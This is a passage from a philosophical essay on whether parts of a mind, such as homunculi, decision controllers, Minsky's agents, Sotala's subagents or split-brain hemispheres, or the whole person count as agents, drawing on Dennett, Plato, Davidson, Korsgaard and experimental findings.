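4. The only explanation on offer is the same one again, that something inside the chooser makes sensible choices.
5. Therefore every chooser contains another, without end.

Positing an inner chooser fails to explain how anyone makes a sensible choice, because we would still need to explain how the chooser does it. Explaining each chooser by another would also require an endless series of them, which no brain has room for. Balderas Rosas (2014), in *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism*, notes that philosophers describe the problem variously as a regress, a vicious circle or begging the question.

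The argument assumes that the inner chooser has the same ability as the person. The psychologist Fred Attneave rejected this assumption in 1961, replying that a regress follows "only if we try to make the homunculus do everything" (quoted in Nizami, 2017, *Reductionism ad absurdum*). If the eyes and the visual areas of the brain have already sorted a scene into objects, whatever uses the result has less to do than the whole person, and a smaller homunculus inside it could have less to do still.

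### Dividing a planner into arithmetic

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known version of this reply in 1978, and quotes it in *Competition in the brain* (2008). In it, a programmer who wants a computer to understand questions in English starts by dividing the task among subsystems that evaluate, remember, discriminate and oversee. These subsystems are homunculi because we describe their jobs in mental terms. The programmer then divides each one into smaller, less clever homunculi, until those left do only things a machine can do, such as picking the larger of two numbers.

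Figdor quotes similar ideas from Jerry Fodor, for whom a homunculus is a temporary stand-in for a set of instructions, and William Lycan, who describes a team whose members are more specialised and less talented than the person. She finds three conditions in this literature: a part's ability must differ from the ability it helps to explain, that ability must be simpler, and the division must continue until no part needs intelligence, at which point the theory has *discharged* its homunculi.

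A model-based controller is a good test, because planning sounds like something that takes intelligence. Suppose a hungry rat can press a lever, which delivers a food pellet 80% of the time, or pull a chain, which delivers sugar water 50% of the time. The pellet is worth 1 to the rat and the sugar water 1.2. The controller divides into four parts:

| Part | In mental terms | What it does |
|---|---|---|
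| Recall | Remembers what each action leads to | Looks up 0.8 for a pellet from the lever and 0.5 for sugar water from the chain |
| Evaluation | Judges how good each result is | Looks up 1 for the pellet, 1.2 for the sugar water and 0 for nothing |
| Combination | Weighs up the prospects | Works out 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 for the lever and 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.6 for the chain |
| Choice | Decides what to do | Picks the larger of 0.8 and 0.6 |

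We can break these parts down further. The stored 0.8 might come from counting pellets and presses, then dividing 40 pellets by 50 presses. A circuit can compare two values by subtracting one from the other and checking whether the result is positive. Handling a reward several actions away requires only more of the same operations.

If an experimenter now spoils the pellets, the rat pulls the chain. This response is sensible, although no part of the controller is itself sensible. The part that multiplies performs the same operation as before on a different number. Dividing the controller into parts therefore shows how it could select actions for their expected outcomes, as an agent does under the working definition, without containing another agent. The arbitrator avoids a regress in the same way, because it only compares two variances.

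However, the table covers only the arithmetic, which is the easy part. It doesn't explain how the rat recognises the lever and the pellet, or how it narrows the results it considers to a few. A full explanation would have to break those abilities into simpler parts too. Artificial neural networks now recognise objects using little more than multiplication, addition and simple thresholds, which suggests that this is possible.

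Nizami argues that the strategy fails. He reasons that if one controller sits inside another, the outer one does not control what the inner one controls, so each has the same amount to do and they do not get simpler. He adds that neurons do not sit inside other neurons. Neither point applies to the parts in the table, which lie side by side and pass numbers to one another. His more serious objection is that *intentionality*, the property of being about something, can never be divided into parts that lack it. The table does not resolve this objection. The stored 0.8 is about pellets only because of how the rat acquired it and what the rat does with it, and philosophers disagree about whether that is enough for intentionality.

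### Personal and subpersonal explanations

In 1969, Dennett distinguished two levels at which we can explain what someone does. The *personal* level deals with people and their sensations and activities, and the *subpersonal* level with their brains and nervous systems. Drayson explains in *The personal/subpersonal distinction* that Dennett's controversial claim was that both kinds of explanation could be psychological. Psychologists had begun to divide abilities such as depth perception into smaller ones and to describe the subsystems responsible for them in mental terms, and Dennett wanted to defend this practice.

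In the two-step task, a player chooses A, lands on the blue screen through a rare transition, wins, and switches to B. At the personal level, she switches because she thinks blue currently offers a good chance of winning and believes that B usually leads there. At the subpersonal level, one subsystem supplies the 0.7 probability that B leads to blue, another multiplies it by the value of the blue option, and a comparison selects B, at 0.57, over A, at 0.53.

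The distinction doesn't settle how the two explanations are related. Fodor and Lycan hold that everyday mental states correspond to states of subsystems, so the player's belief about B might be the stored 0.7. But she probably has no belief that corresponds to 0.57. The philosopher Stephen Stich called states like this one *subdoxastic*, meaning that a person has no conscious access to them and can't use them in reasoning or speech. His examples include the rules of grammar that a child's brain stores while learning to talk. Many writers now use "subpersonal" only for subdoxastic states, and Drayson warns that this has made the word ambiguous.

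Other philosophers, including John McDowell and Jennifer Hornsby, distinguish personal from subpersonal explanations differently. For them, a personal explanation shows that an action was reasonable given the person's beliefs and desires, while a subpersonal explanation gives only causes and is not psychology at all. On this view, the comparison of 0.57 with 0.53 may cause the player to switch, but it isn't her reason for switching.

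### Whether a part of a person can decide

Neuroscientists often say that a part of the brain decides, predicts or believes something. Some philosophers regard this as a logical mistake, whatever the experiments show. Anthony Kenny used the term "homunculus fallacy" for applying words for human beings to things that are not sufficiently like human beings. In 2003, the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker criticized a similar mistake, which they called the *mereological fallacy*, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes.

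Bennett and Hacker's argument begins with Wittgenstein's remark that only a living human being, or something that behaves like one, can see, be deaf or be conscious. A word like "decide" gets its meaning from what people and other animals do. Someone decides when she considers her options, settles on one and acts on it or announces it. A brain does none of this, so in their view the claim that a brain decides is nonsense rather than a hypothesis. A person needs a working brain to decide, just as she needs lungs to sing, but the person does the deciding and the singing.

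A theory whose parts become simpler at every step avoids the regress, but it still commits the mereological fallacy if it describes those parts as deciding. Balderas Rosas reports that Kenny, Bennett and Hacker all accept that this wording is not strictly a fallacy in itself. It does harm by encouraging mistaken conclusions. Someone who reads that a rat's model-free controller "believes" the lever is worth pressing might conclude that the controller has reasons for its belief, or that the rat holds two contradictory beliefs.

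Dennett replied that the parts resemble the person closely enough for the same words to be useful, though in a weaker sense. He described the parts' abilities as "hemi-demi-semi-proto-quasi-pseudo" versions of the person's. Bennett and Hacker make an exception for words that scientists use in an extended or metaphorical sense, so much of the dispute is about whether the weaker sense is clear enough. It usually is for the controllers in this literature, because a statement such as "The controller values the lever at 0.8" is shorthand for an equation that can be written out. "The prefrontal cortex wants to lose weight" can't be translated into an equation in this way.

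### Parts as capable as the whole

Figdor thinks parts may have mental abilities in the full sense. In other sciences, a whole and its parts often do the same thing. A planet rotates, and so do the nuclei of its atoms. Nobody claims that the nuclei only "quasi-rotate", because the same equations describe both.

Figdor argues that psychology is acquiring equations that can do the same job. In the *drift-diffusion model*, a person deciding whether a blurred picture shows a house or a face accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one of the answers. A lower threshold makes people faster but less accurate. Researchers developed the model from human choices and later found that it also fit decisions by fruit flies, which they could not have known in advance. If such a model also fits a part of the brain, Figdor sees no reason to deny that the part decides. She gives the prediction-error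 model of learning as another example, since Sutton and Barto suggested in 1981 that it might describe groups of neurons as well as whole animals.

Figdor argues that if we explain a whole's ability by a part with the same ability, the explanation is incomplete but not circular, because we can go on to explain how the part does it. This seems right. Suppose a region of the brain accumulates evidence just as the person does. That region helps to explain the person's decisions if we can say how its cells add up their signals. A regress would follow only if every part that decides had to contain another part that decides. So the parts need not become less intelligent at every step, as long as we eventually reach parts that have no intelligence.

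Her use of equations to identify mental abilities is less convincing. Suppose someone moves a thermometer from a 10°C porch into a 20°C room, and each minute its reading closes a quarter of the remaining gap. The reading is 12.5°C after one minute and 14.4°C after two. It follows the prediction-error rule with a learning rate of 0.25 and γ at 0, but few people would say that the thermometer is learning to predict the room's temperature. Figdor accepts that a word may change meaning when a model fits something new, so the fit alone can't show that a group of neurons predicts in the sense that a person does.

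### Neurons that compete

In Dennett's 1978 account, the homunculi have different jobs but work towards one goal. In 2008, Dennett still thought the strategy basically right, but he regretted calling the homunculi a "committee" and saying that a "machine" could replace the simplest of them. The components of a computer do not have to compete to survive, because each gets all the power it needs. He had come to believe that neurons do compete, for energy and raw materials, and that those with more influence in their networks do better. He suggested that they "buy" this influence with chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin.

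Dennett does not think that neurons are conscious in any rich sense. He compares them to yeast cells and describes them as good team players, unlike cancer cells. He says his mistake was to stop dividing the mind into simpler parts at least one step too early. In his 2017 book, *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, he places the mindless parts inside the neuron, among its proteins and microtubules.

The division therefore still ends in mechanism, but unlike the clerks, who have no aims apart from the office's work, the neurons pursue their own upkeep. The animal behaves sensibly only if the brain is organised so that what is good for the neurons is also good for the animal.

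Gessell and De Brigard (2018), in *The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science*, think that this change causes more trouble than Dennett recognises. A psychologist working from the top down might divide memory into encoding and retrieval, then look for brain networks that do each. A biologist working from the bottom up would ask what the neurons respond to, and might find a network that predicts whether some property is present in its input. That property may appear nowhere in the psychologist's account of memory. If so, the two hierarchies won't match, and there may be no network whose function is retrieval.

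Some recordings fit the top-down divisions poorly. For example, some macaque neurons carried both model-based and model-free values, so we can't assign them to one controller. But explaining this requires only that a cell can serve several functions, not that it has goals of its own. The neurons could still carry out the planner's arithmetic together, just as traders who each want only to make money can jointly set a price that none of them chose.

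The evidence that neurons are agents is also weak. Gessell and De Brigard point out that neurons are more complicated than simple switches. They can signal through direct junctions, release transmitters that affect whole circuits, and exchange genetic material, and they may carry signals about more than one stimulus. But a complicated component need not be an agent. Dennett calls anything an agent if we can usefully predict its behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it. He likens neurons to the learners that the psychologist B. F. Skinner described, which repeat whatever has brought them rewards. A neuron like that would resemble a model-free controller, and would not be an agent under the working definition.

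### Minsky's society of mind

Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, used "agent" for something much simpler than a neuron with its own interests. *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) traces his theory to a robot that he, Seymour Papert and their students built to copy structures made of children's blocks. The robot needed hundreds of small programs, and no method worked well alone, even for recognising a block. Minsky and Papert concluded that intelligence must come from many different processes working together.

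In *The World of Blocks*, part of his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, Minsky imagines a child whose mind contains an agent called Builder, which makes towers. Builder depends on simpler agents, such as Find and Get. Minsky warns that we must check at every step that none of the agents is itself intelligent. Otherwise the theory would resemble a nineteenth-century chess-playing machine that had a man hidden inside. Dennett placed the same requirement on his homunculi.

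Builder seems from the outside to know how to make towers, but inside it has only switches that turn one another on and off. Minsky calls Builder an *agency* when he considers what it accomplishes as a unit, and an *agent* when he considers it as one part of a larger process. The book's *Glossary and Bibliography* defines an agent as any part or process of the mind that is simple enough to understand by itself. According to Singh, a typical agent is about the size of a subroutine, a short section of a computer program. An agent in this sense is just a component, but in an unpublished draft from 1976, Minsky and Papert had called the agents "sub-persons" and suggested that when people talk to themselves, the participants really exist.

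Some of Minsky's agencies come closer to being agents in the usual sense. One kind, which he calls a *difference-engine*, contains a description of a desired state and acts to make the present state more like it. The *Glossary and Bibliography* adds that a person's agencies may have different goals without the person being aware of them. If a difference-engine also predicts the results of its actions, it meets the working definition, even though none of its parts does.

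In *Conflict*, Minsky gives the child another agent, Wrecker, which would smash the tower now, while Builder would make it taller. He assumes that a long conflict between them weakens Play-with-Blocks, the agent that activated them both, and makes it less able to hold off rivals such as Play-with-Dolls. If the conflict continues, it weakens Play itself, and Eat or Sleep may take over. This would settle the matter without an arbitrator to compare the two goals, but the child might neither finish the tower nor knock it down. Singh notes that few people have tried to build much of such a mind, so it is hard to know how well it would work.

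### Sotala's multiagent models

The subagents in Kaj Sotala's *Sequence on non-agent and multiagent models of mind* (2019) are larger than Minsky's agents and more like characters. Sotala's *Sequence introduction* argues that treating a person as one agent with beliefs and goals is often useful but fails to predict some of what people do. It describes *akrasia*, acting against one's own better judgment, as a disagreement between subagents.

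The main model draws on Internal Family Systems, a form of psychotherapy that treats the mind as a collection of parts. In *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model*, Sotala designs an imaginary robot that has to avoid disasters such as burning itself on a stove. A *fear model* learns which sights and events have preceded harm, and raises an alarm when it detects them. A *manager* learns which situations would set off the alarm and tries to keep the robot out of them. A *firefighter* tries to stop the alarm once it has started. A planner favours whatever it expects to bring the most reward, but it has few votes on what the robot does.

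The subagents vote on what enters a shared workspace that can hold one thing at a time, such as a feeling or an intention. At each step, the robot picks an item at random, with probability proportional to its votes. It acts on an intention only if that intention stays in the workspace for several steps. Suppose three steps in a row are enough, and the intention to make breakfast has 6 of the 10 votes. Its chance of being picked three times in a row is 0.6³, about 22%. If a manager adds 5 votes for an unrelated thought, breakfast has 6 of 15 votes, and its chance falls to 0.4³, about 6%. The manager has made breakfast much less likely without voting against it. To the robot, this might look like forgetfulness or a lack of interest.

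Some readers objected that dividing a person into smaller people explains nothing. The robot mostly avoids this objection because its subagents are learning programs, which a programmer could divide further. The subagents are not all agents to the same degree. The fear model responds to cues, much as a Pavlovian system does. The planner selects actions for the reward it expects, so it meets the working definition of an agent, although *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* also calls it "a module". A manager meets the definition if it blocks a trip to the kitchen because it predicts that the trip would cause fear. If it has only learned that certain votes usually precede less fear, it is more like a model-free controller. Sotala's description fits either case.

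The managers and the planner also have different goals, since a manager works to prevent fear while the planner works to obtain reward. A manager can therefore achieve its goal without doing anything about the actual danger, for example by stopping the robot from thinking about the stove.

Sotala presents the robot as a reason to think that something like Internal Family Systems could be true, not as proof, and acknowledges that there is conspicuously little peer-reviewed evidence for the therapy. Akrasia does not require subagents with separate goals. In Ainslie's theory, a single valuation process can make someone act against her earlier plans. A robot with a single planner that subtracted expected fear from expected reward would also stay away from the stove. But it would normally have to consider going near the stove before it could reject the idea, whereas a manager can learn to keep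 the idea out of the workspace.

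## Whether the agent is the part, the whole or neither

The planner in Sotala's imaginary robot is an agent under the working definition. But the definition leaves open whether an agent's goals have to be its own, and whether something that abandons every decision a moment after making it can be an agent. Four separate tests are useful because a part of a mind may pass some and fail others.

### Four tests of agency

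Something passes the *outcome test* if it acts because it expects a certain result and wants it. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, defend a strict version of this test for animals. They accept explaining an animal's action by beliefs and desires only if experiments show that the animal believes the action causes the result, wants the result, and acts because this belief and desire together make the action sensible. Experimenters can test for the desire by devaluing a food, and for the belief by changing what the action leads to.

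Pigeons fail this test when they peck at a signal for food even though every peck cancels the food. Heyes and Dickinson describe one that stopped pecking, got food again and then went back to pecking. It did this twice in 40 trials. A pigeon that understood the effect of pecking would have stopped for good, but this one resumed because stopping had brought the food back.

Failing the test once is not conclusive, because the experimenter may have changed the wrong thing. Suppose hungry rats have learned to work for sugar water, and an experimenter makes them thirsty instead. If they kept working just as hard, that would not prove that they do not act on a desire for sugar water, because Heyes and Dickinson point out that rats do adjust if they have previously drunk it while thirsty. Heyes and Dickinson still insist that some results must count against attributing beliefs and desires to an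 animal, since otherwise people could attribute them even to sunflowers that turn towards the light.

The other tests concern goals, control and conflict. Something has a *goal of its own* if that goal could go unmet while the rest of the animal achieved all of its goals. It has *control* if it can determine what the body does. It can *settle conflicts* if it can choose between competing goals and stick to its choice when the rejected goal becomes more tempting.

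### Five candidates

| Candidate | Outcome test | Goal of its own | Control | Settles conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free controller | No | No | Often, after long training | No |
| Model-based controller | Yes | No | Sometimes | In part |
| Hunger module | Depends on its design | Yes | Shared with other modules | No |
| Interest | In part | Yes | While it is dominant | Not alone |
| Whole animal | For some actions | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |

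A model-free controller fails the outcome test by design, because its value for the lever stays at 1 after the experimenter spoils the food. That value contains no information about the spoiled food, so when an overtrained rat keeps pressing, the controller is not resisting a reason to stop, although the rat may seem to be sticking to a decision.

A model-based controller passes the outcome test, but it has no goal of its own. In the model by Daw and colleagues, it estimates the same reward as the model-free controller, so neither can succeed at the other's expense. It can weigh food against danger in a single search, but another process determines whether the body acts on the result. It may also abandon its plans. If it discounts rewards hyperbolically and recalculates every day, it will plan to wait for the 100 but switch to the 50 when the 50 is less than two days away.

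The hunger module in the simulations by Dulberg and colleagues has its own goal, because an animal can have plenty of water and still starve. It stores only values, so it fails the outcome test, though a module with its own model of where food comes from would pass. It is less clear that hunger works this way in real rats. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* reports that rats trained to press a lever while hungry kept pressing as much when full until they had eaten the food while full. Hunger seems to affect the pressing by changing how much the rats value the food when they eat it. This is more consistent with a planner that uses a remembered value for food than with a module that competes directly for control of the lever.

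An interest, as Ainslie uses the term, has its own goal by definition, and it controls the body while it is dominant. Cheever's interest in a productive evening can lead him to give the whiskey away after breakfast. By noon it is the weaker interest, so it cannot make him keep a resolution on its own. If he does keep the resolution, it is because he now sees the drink as part of a series, which changes how the two rewards compare.

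The whole animal passes the control test trivially, since the rat presses the lever whichever controller determines the action. Whether it passes the outcome test depends on the action. In the experiment with two boxes, the same rats took the value of the food into account at the lever they had been lightly trained on, but not at the one they had been heavily trained on. The outcome test therefore distinguishes between actions as well as between possible agents, and a rat could be the agent of one lever press and not of another a few minutes later.

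### Plato's argument from inner conflict

No candidate passes every test in every case, so the choice between part and whole depends partly on which tests matter. The oldest argument for the parts relies on conflict. Plato, in *Republic*, has Socrates ask whether we learn, get angry and feel hunger with three different parts of ourselves or with the whole soul each time. His argument for different parts runs roughly as follows:

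1. Nothing can act in opposite ways towards the same thing, at the same time and with the same part of itself.
2. Some thirsty people are drawn to a drink and hold back from it at the same time.
3. Being drawn to a drink and holding back from it are opposites.
4. So one part of such a person is drawn to the drink, and a different part holds back.

Plato says that when an archer seems to push a bow away and pull it closer at once, one hand is pushing and the other is pulling. In the same way, appetite pulls a thirsty person toward drinking while reason restrains him. Plato adds a third part, spirit, which is the source of anger. His example is Leontius, who wanted to look at some corpses he passed at a place of execution but was also disgusted. He covered his head for a while, then ran up to the corpses with his eyes wide open and cursed his eyes for wanting the sight.

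*Two Kinds of Mental Conflict in Republic IV*, by Barry and Nally, quotes an objection by the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre that counts against the third step. A person can have both a desire to drink and a desire not to drink, even though she cannot satisfy both, so the desires are not opposites in the sense the argument needs. A single planner might add 3 to the value of a drink because it relieves thirst and subtract 4 because the water may be dirty. It would have a reason to drink and a reason not to, although one calculation produced the final value of −1.

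Plato partly answers this by insisting that thirst is a desire simply for drink, not for good drink, so learning that the water is dirty does not remove it. A thirsty person still wants to drink after deciding not to. A single sum of −1 does not explain this, but a separate process that responds to water regardless of what the planner concludes would. That process could be as simple as a Pavlovian response, which requires no beliefs about what drinking leads to. Plato's argument therefore supports separate subsystems more than it supports separate agents.

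The argument from opposite impulses may also support too many parts. When a hungry and thirsty animal has food on its left and water on its right, two appetites draw it in opposite directions. If opposite impulses always require different parts, appetite itself must have parts, and so must any of those parts that can pull in two directions.

Plato's parts of the soul are agents only if each can work out how to get what it wants. Bobonich, in *Agency in Plato's Republic*, thinks Plato believed they could, and that he believed even appetite can reason about means and ends. Other scholars take appetite to be much more primitive. Roelofs, in *You are both one self and many selves*, suggests that how strongly inner conflict supports counting several selves depends on what a self is. One person could have several conflicting selves if a self is a personality or set of values that emerges from mental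 processes. But if a self is whatever underlies those processes and makes them possible, conflict between the processes is no reason to count more than one.

### Davidson and Pears on divided minds

Donald Davidson gave a different reason for dividing the mind in a 1982 essay. In his example, a man in a park trips over a branch and throws it into a hedge. On the tram home, he worries that it may stick out and hurt someone, so he gets off and goes back to return it to the path. He does this although he thinks that, all things considered, he should not bother. His wish to move the branch is a reason for going back. It also causes him to ignore his principle of doing what he thinks best, but it is not a reason for ignoring that principle.

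Davidson observed that one person's mental state commonly causes another person's without being a reason for it. If I grow a beautiful flower because I want to lure you into my garden, my wish causes your desire to see the flower but is not a reason for it. He argued that something similar can happen within one person if the mind has partly independent divisions. Beliefs and desires within each division support one another as reasons, but a desire in one division can affect another division merely as a cause.

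One objection is that a cause can fail to be a reason without coming from a separate division of the mind. Tiredness or a drug, for example, can make someone ignore a principle. Davidson would reply that tiredness is not a mental state with content, whereas the man's wish is, and that the wish makes sense of his trip back to the park. Even so, Davidson did not think that the divisions had to be independent agents. They needed only enough structure for some of a person's beliefs and desires to work together without the rest.

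In his 1984 book *Motivated Irrationality*, David Pears proposed that a subsystem may form around a person's wish to believe something. If a man at a party wants to believe that he is fit to drive home, for example, the subsystem could keep the evidence that he is drunk away from the main system and steer him towards reassuring thoughts. It would have its own goal and choose means to it, so it would be much closer to an agent than Davidson's divisions.

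Mark Johnston replied that it is hard to see why such a subsystem would deceive the man. If it knows that he is drunk, it gains nothing when the rest of him believes otherwise. Johnston proposed that an anxious wish can produce a comforting belief directly, without any intention to deceive. The outcome test could in principle distinguish the two accounts. If a friend took the man's car keys, believing he was sober would no longer achieve anything. A subsystem that promoted the belief for its results should then stop, while a mere tendency to think reassuring thoughts could continue. The test would be difficult to run in practice, because the belief might still make him feel better about himself.

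### Korsgaard's argument for the whole

Christine Korsgaard contrasts two ways of understanding inner conflict. In the *combat model*, reason and desire fight, and the person does whatever the winner wants. In the *constitutional model*, which Korsgaard finds in Plato and Kant, the parts have roles in a procedure: appetite makes proposals, reason decides whether to accept them, and spirit carries out the decision. Plato's comparison of the soul to a city shows why the difference matters. A city has decided to remove a wall if an assembly votes to do so under the city's constitution, even if some citizens vote against it, but not if one faction wins a street fight and tears the wall down.

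Korsgaard's argument can be set out in this way:

1. A person has one body, which cannot both take a drink and leave it, so something has to settle her conflicts.
2. If the strongest desire settles them just by being strongest, the result is something that happens in her and not something she does.
3. But people do act.
4. So when a person acts, a procedure that belongs to her as a whole settles the conflict, and the agent is the whole person.

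Thomas Hobbes would have rejected the second premise. For him, the will is the last desire before the action. When Leontius runs up to the corpses, he acts on his own desire, and no procedure needs to approve it. Korsgaard could answer that this makes it hard to understand why Leontius curses his eyes, as if something had overcome him. But his reaction shows only that he regrets the desire or does not identify with it, not that someone else looked at the corpses.

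It can also be hard to tell a fight from a constitution in an actual brain. In the earlier example of the food and water modules, an animal that followed the strongest single value went left, while an animal that added the values went right. Adding the values is more like a constitution, since every module's values affect the result, even those of the modules that lose. Yet circuits would carry out either rule by turning numbers into movement. Korsgaard requires more than this of people, who must be able to step back from a desire and decide whether it is a good reason to act. Korsgaard still regards other animals as agents, with instinct as their constitution, so on this view even a rat is an agent as a whole.

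The first premise shows only that having one body creates a need for coordination. A single agent can meet that need, but so can two agents who cooperate or a circuit that is not an agent at all. Two people in a pantomime horse, for example, have to walk in one direction, but they are still two people. Korsgaard accepts something close to this. If the two hemispheres of a brain sent contradictory orders to the limbs, neither would achieve anything, so they would have to reach a joint decision. On Korsgaard's view, deciding together makes them one agent, even if they were not one beforehand.

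### The intentional stance and frames of reference

Dennett's *intentional stance* is the practice of predicting what something will do by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. It is one of three ways to make predictions. From the physical stance we use the laws of physics, and from the design stance we use what a thing is built to do. A chess player facing a computer could in principle calculate its next move from its circuits, but will do far better by assuming that it wants to win. This suggests an argument that the question of part or whole has no single answer:

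1. To be an agent is to be something whose behaviour we can usefully predict from the intentional stance.
2. What is useful depends on what we want to predict and what we already know.
3. So whether a part or the whole is an agent depends partly on us.

To predict whether a lightly trained rat will press a lever for spoiled food, it is useful to treat the whole rat as an agent. Treating the rat as two controllers may work better for predicting how a brain lesion will change its pressing.

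Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, make a related argument about any system with inputs and outputs. They require an agent to have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that we can judge each of these four conditions only after making a choice that the system does not determine. Together, these choices make up a *reference frame*.

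We can draw an agent's boundary in more than one place. Niels Bohr observed that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. With a rat, we could draw the boundary around the whole body, and the agent's actions would be lever presses. We could also draw it around the model-based controller. The rest of the brain would then be part of the agent's environment, and the agent's actions would be the signals the controller sends to the arbitrator.

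Goals are no easier to identify, because any behaviour is consistent with some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20°C behaves exactly like a device whose goal is to do so. A reward of zero for every outcome is consistent with any behaviour, since it makes every action equally good. To rule out such goals, an observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations. Whether something is the source of its actions can also depend on which variables a causal model includes. Whether something adapts depends on what counts as a change. A fixed rule that gives a different action for each input is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

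Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they have not formally defined a reference frame or proved their claim. A more basic problem is that something can depend on a frame and still be real. A passenger walking along a train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the ground, and both are facts. Similarly, once we have fixed a boundary and decided what counts as a goal, it may be a fact that the model-based controller is an agent and the model-free one is not. The argument then shows that we must specify a frame before we can answer "Which is the agent?", but it does not show that nothing is an agent.

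Some frames are also better than others. Jonathan Bennett argues in *Cognitive ethology* that describing an animal by its goals is justified when this reveals patterns that a mechanistic explanation does not easily show, and that further evidence can remove the justification. Someone who saw the pigeon peck just once might say that it believed pecking would bring food. After two full cycles of stopping and starting, this description predicts worse than one that mentions only the signal and the food. This difference in prediction does not depend on us, although what we find useful does.

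### Ismael's ship

Dennett has also argued that the self is a useful fiction. He and Nicholas Humphrey compare a person to a termite colony, which builds mounds and sends out raiding parties although its termites are "quite uninfluenced by any master-plan". Ismael (2006), in *Saving the Baby*, agrees that the brain contains no inner ruler, but argues that a person is organised differently from a colony, using the example of a ship that steers by a map.

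The crew take readings from instruments, and a computer combines them to mark the ship's position on a map. The computer then compares possible routes to the destination, chooses a heading and sends orders back to the crew. The crew could be automatons with no idea where the ship is, because only the map contains that information. Suppose a lookout reports a light on the left. A ship without a map might always respond to such a light in the same way, while Ismael's ship can turn towards it if it marks the harbour and away if it marks a reef.

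Ismael distinguishes three ways to organise such a system:

- In a self-organising system, each source of information feeds its own motor system, and coordinated behaviour emerges from their combined activity.
- In a navigating system, the information meets on one map, goes through something like deliberation and then guides the body.
- In the system Ismael attributes to Dennett, the information meets and goes through deliberation, but the result is only a story for others, while separate subsystems control the body.

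These are different causal structures, and which one a brain has does not depend on how anyone describes it. Ismael thinks that a person is partly a navigating system, with a map that includes the person's own thoughts, history and commitments. This map produces the running commentary in the person's head. Ismael compares the commentary to the voice of a supreme court, whose rulings belong to the court and not to any one justice. Searching the brain for the part that is the self would be as mistaken as searching the bench for the justice who "really" made a ruling.

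This is a good answer to the claim that unity is only something observers attribute. It is a weaker account of how much unity people have, because that depends on how often the commentary directs their actions rather than merely explaining them afterwards. Ismael grants that we deliberate less than we think, and notes that Dennett sometimes gives the commentary a real function. Ismael also says that whether selves "exist" is much less interesting than the difference in organisation.

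### Facts and the word "agent"

Two researchers could accept every result about the overtrained rat and still disagree about whether its model-based controller is an agent. One might say that the controller is an agent that has lost control of the lever, and the other that only the rat can be an agent, because the controller has no goal of its own. No experiment can settle their disagreement, because they predict the same number of presses in every experiment and differ only over what the word "agent" requires. Much of the disagreement between Korsgaard and Hobbes is similar. Both can accept that Leontius's desire was stronger than his disgust and still disagree about whether that is enough to make looking at the corpses his action.

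Other disagreements are about facts, even when people use the same word to state them, such as whether animals have separate learners for hunger and thirst, whether a self-deceiver's hidden process responds to the consequences of the deception, and whether a person's inner commentary guides her behaviour. As Drayson notes, explaining a person by her subsystems does not establish what exists without further claims.

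The choice of word can still matter, because saying that Cheever's interest in whiskey took the drink may seem to excuse Cheever. But whether to blame him depends on facts, such as whether he could have foreseen and prevented the lapse, and on a moral view about which of those facts count. We can't settle either by calling the interest an agent.

### Split-brain patients

Researchers disagree about both the facts of split-brain cases and how to apply the word "agent" to them. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the *corpus callosum*, the band of fibres that connects the brain's two hemispheres. Each hemisphere receives the opposite half of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand, and in most people only the left hemisphere can produce speech. An experimenter can therefore show a picture to one hemisphere and test what the other can report. Roger Sperry shared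 the 1981 Nobel Prize for research on such patients (Zaidel and Fabri, 2024, *The legacy of Dr. Roger W. Sperry*).

de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, describe the classic findings. When a picture appeared on the left, patients said that they had seen nothing, but picked out the matching object with their left hand. A patient known as Joe saw the word "Texas" on the left and drew a cowboy hat with his left hand, without being able to explain why. In another experiment, a number appeared on his left and he tried to guess it aloud, while his left hand pointed up or down to tell him to go higher or lower. He seemed to be two agents playing a guessing game, though he may have known the number all along and had trouble saying it.

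Outside the laboratory, these patients behave much like anyone else and report feeling unchanged. In *Split brain*, Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017) found signs of unity inside it too. As in earlier studies, their two patients could not compare a shape on the left with one on the right. But they could report what appeared anywhere in the visual field, well above chance, whether they answered with the left hand, with the right hand or in words. This held even for answers they gave with high confidence, which the researchers took as a sign of conscious perception. They concluded that the operation divides perception without creating two conscious perceivers.

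In *Unifying control over the body* (2018), Volz, Hillyard and colleagues replied that two perceivers could produce the same answers. Over many years, the hemispheres might have learned *cross-cueing*, signalling to each other through tiny movements of the eyes or face. An earlier patient could name any number from 2 to 9 that appeared on his left, but took steadily longer for larger numbers. He explained that he counted silently until one number "stood out". Each hemisphere may also have some control over the hand on its own side. When another patient saw "hot" with one hemisphere and "dog" with the other, his left hand drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, but never a hot dog. Some information may also cross through deeper connections that surgeons leave intact.

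Volz and colleagues also cite evidence for two separate streams of visual consciousness. Split-brain patients searched a display about twice as fast when half of it appeared on each side as when all of it appeared on one side. People with intact brains were no faster when the display was divided. This suggests that the hemispheres can search independently, but independent processing is also common in healthy brains, and most of it is unconscious.

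Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023), in *Visual integration across fixation*, report that a patient called DDC did no better than chance when he compared shapes on opposite sides. Yet he was highly confident on 52% of these trials, compared with 21% when both shapes were on the same side and he did better than chance. In a second experiment, he saw a square or a circle, then a symbol that told him either to report the shape or to choose an X. He could combine the shape and the symbol even when they appeared on opposite sides. The researchers propose that the operation cuts off a fast, automatic route between the hemispheres but leaves a slow, deliberate one. However, they estimate that cross-cueing can carry about one bit of information, or one yes-or-no answer. That would be enough to tell a square from a circle, so the second experiment does not rule out cross-cueing.

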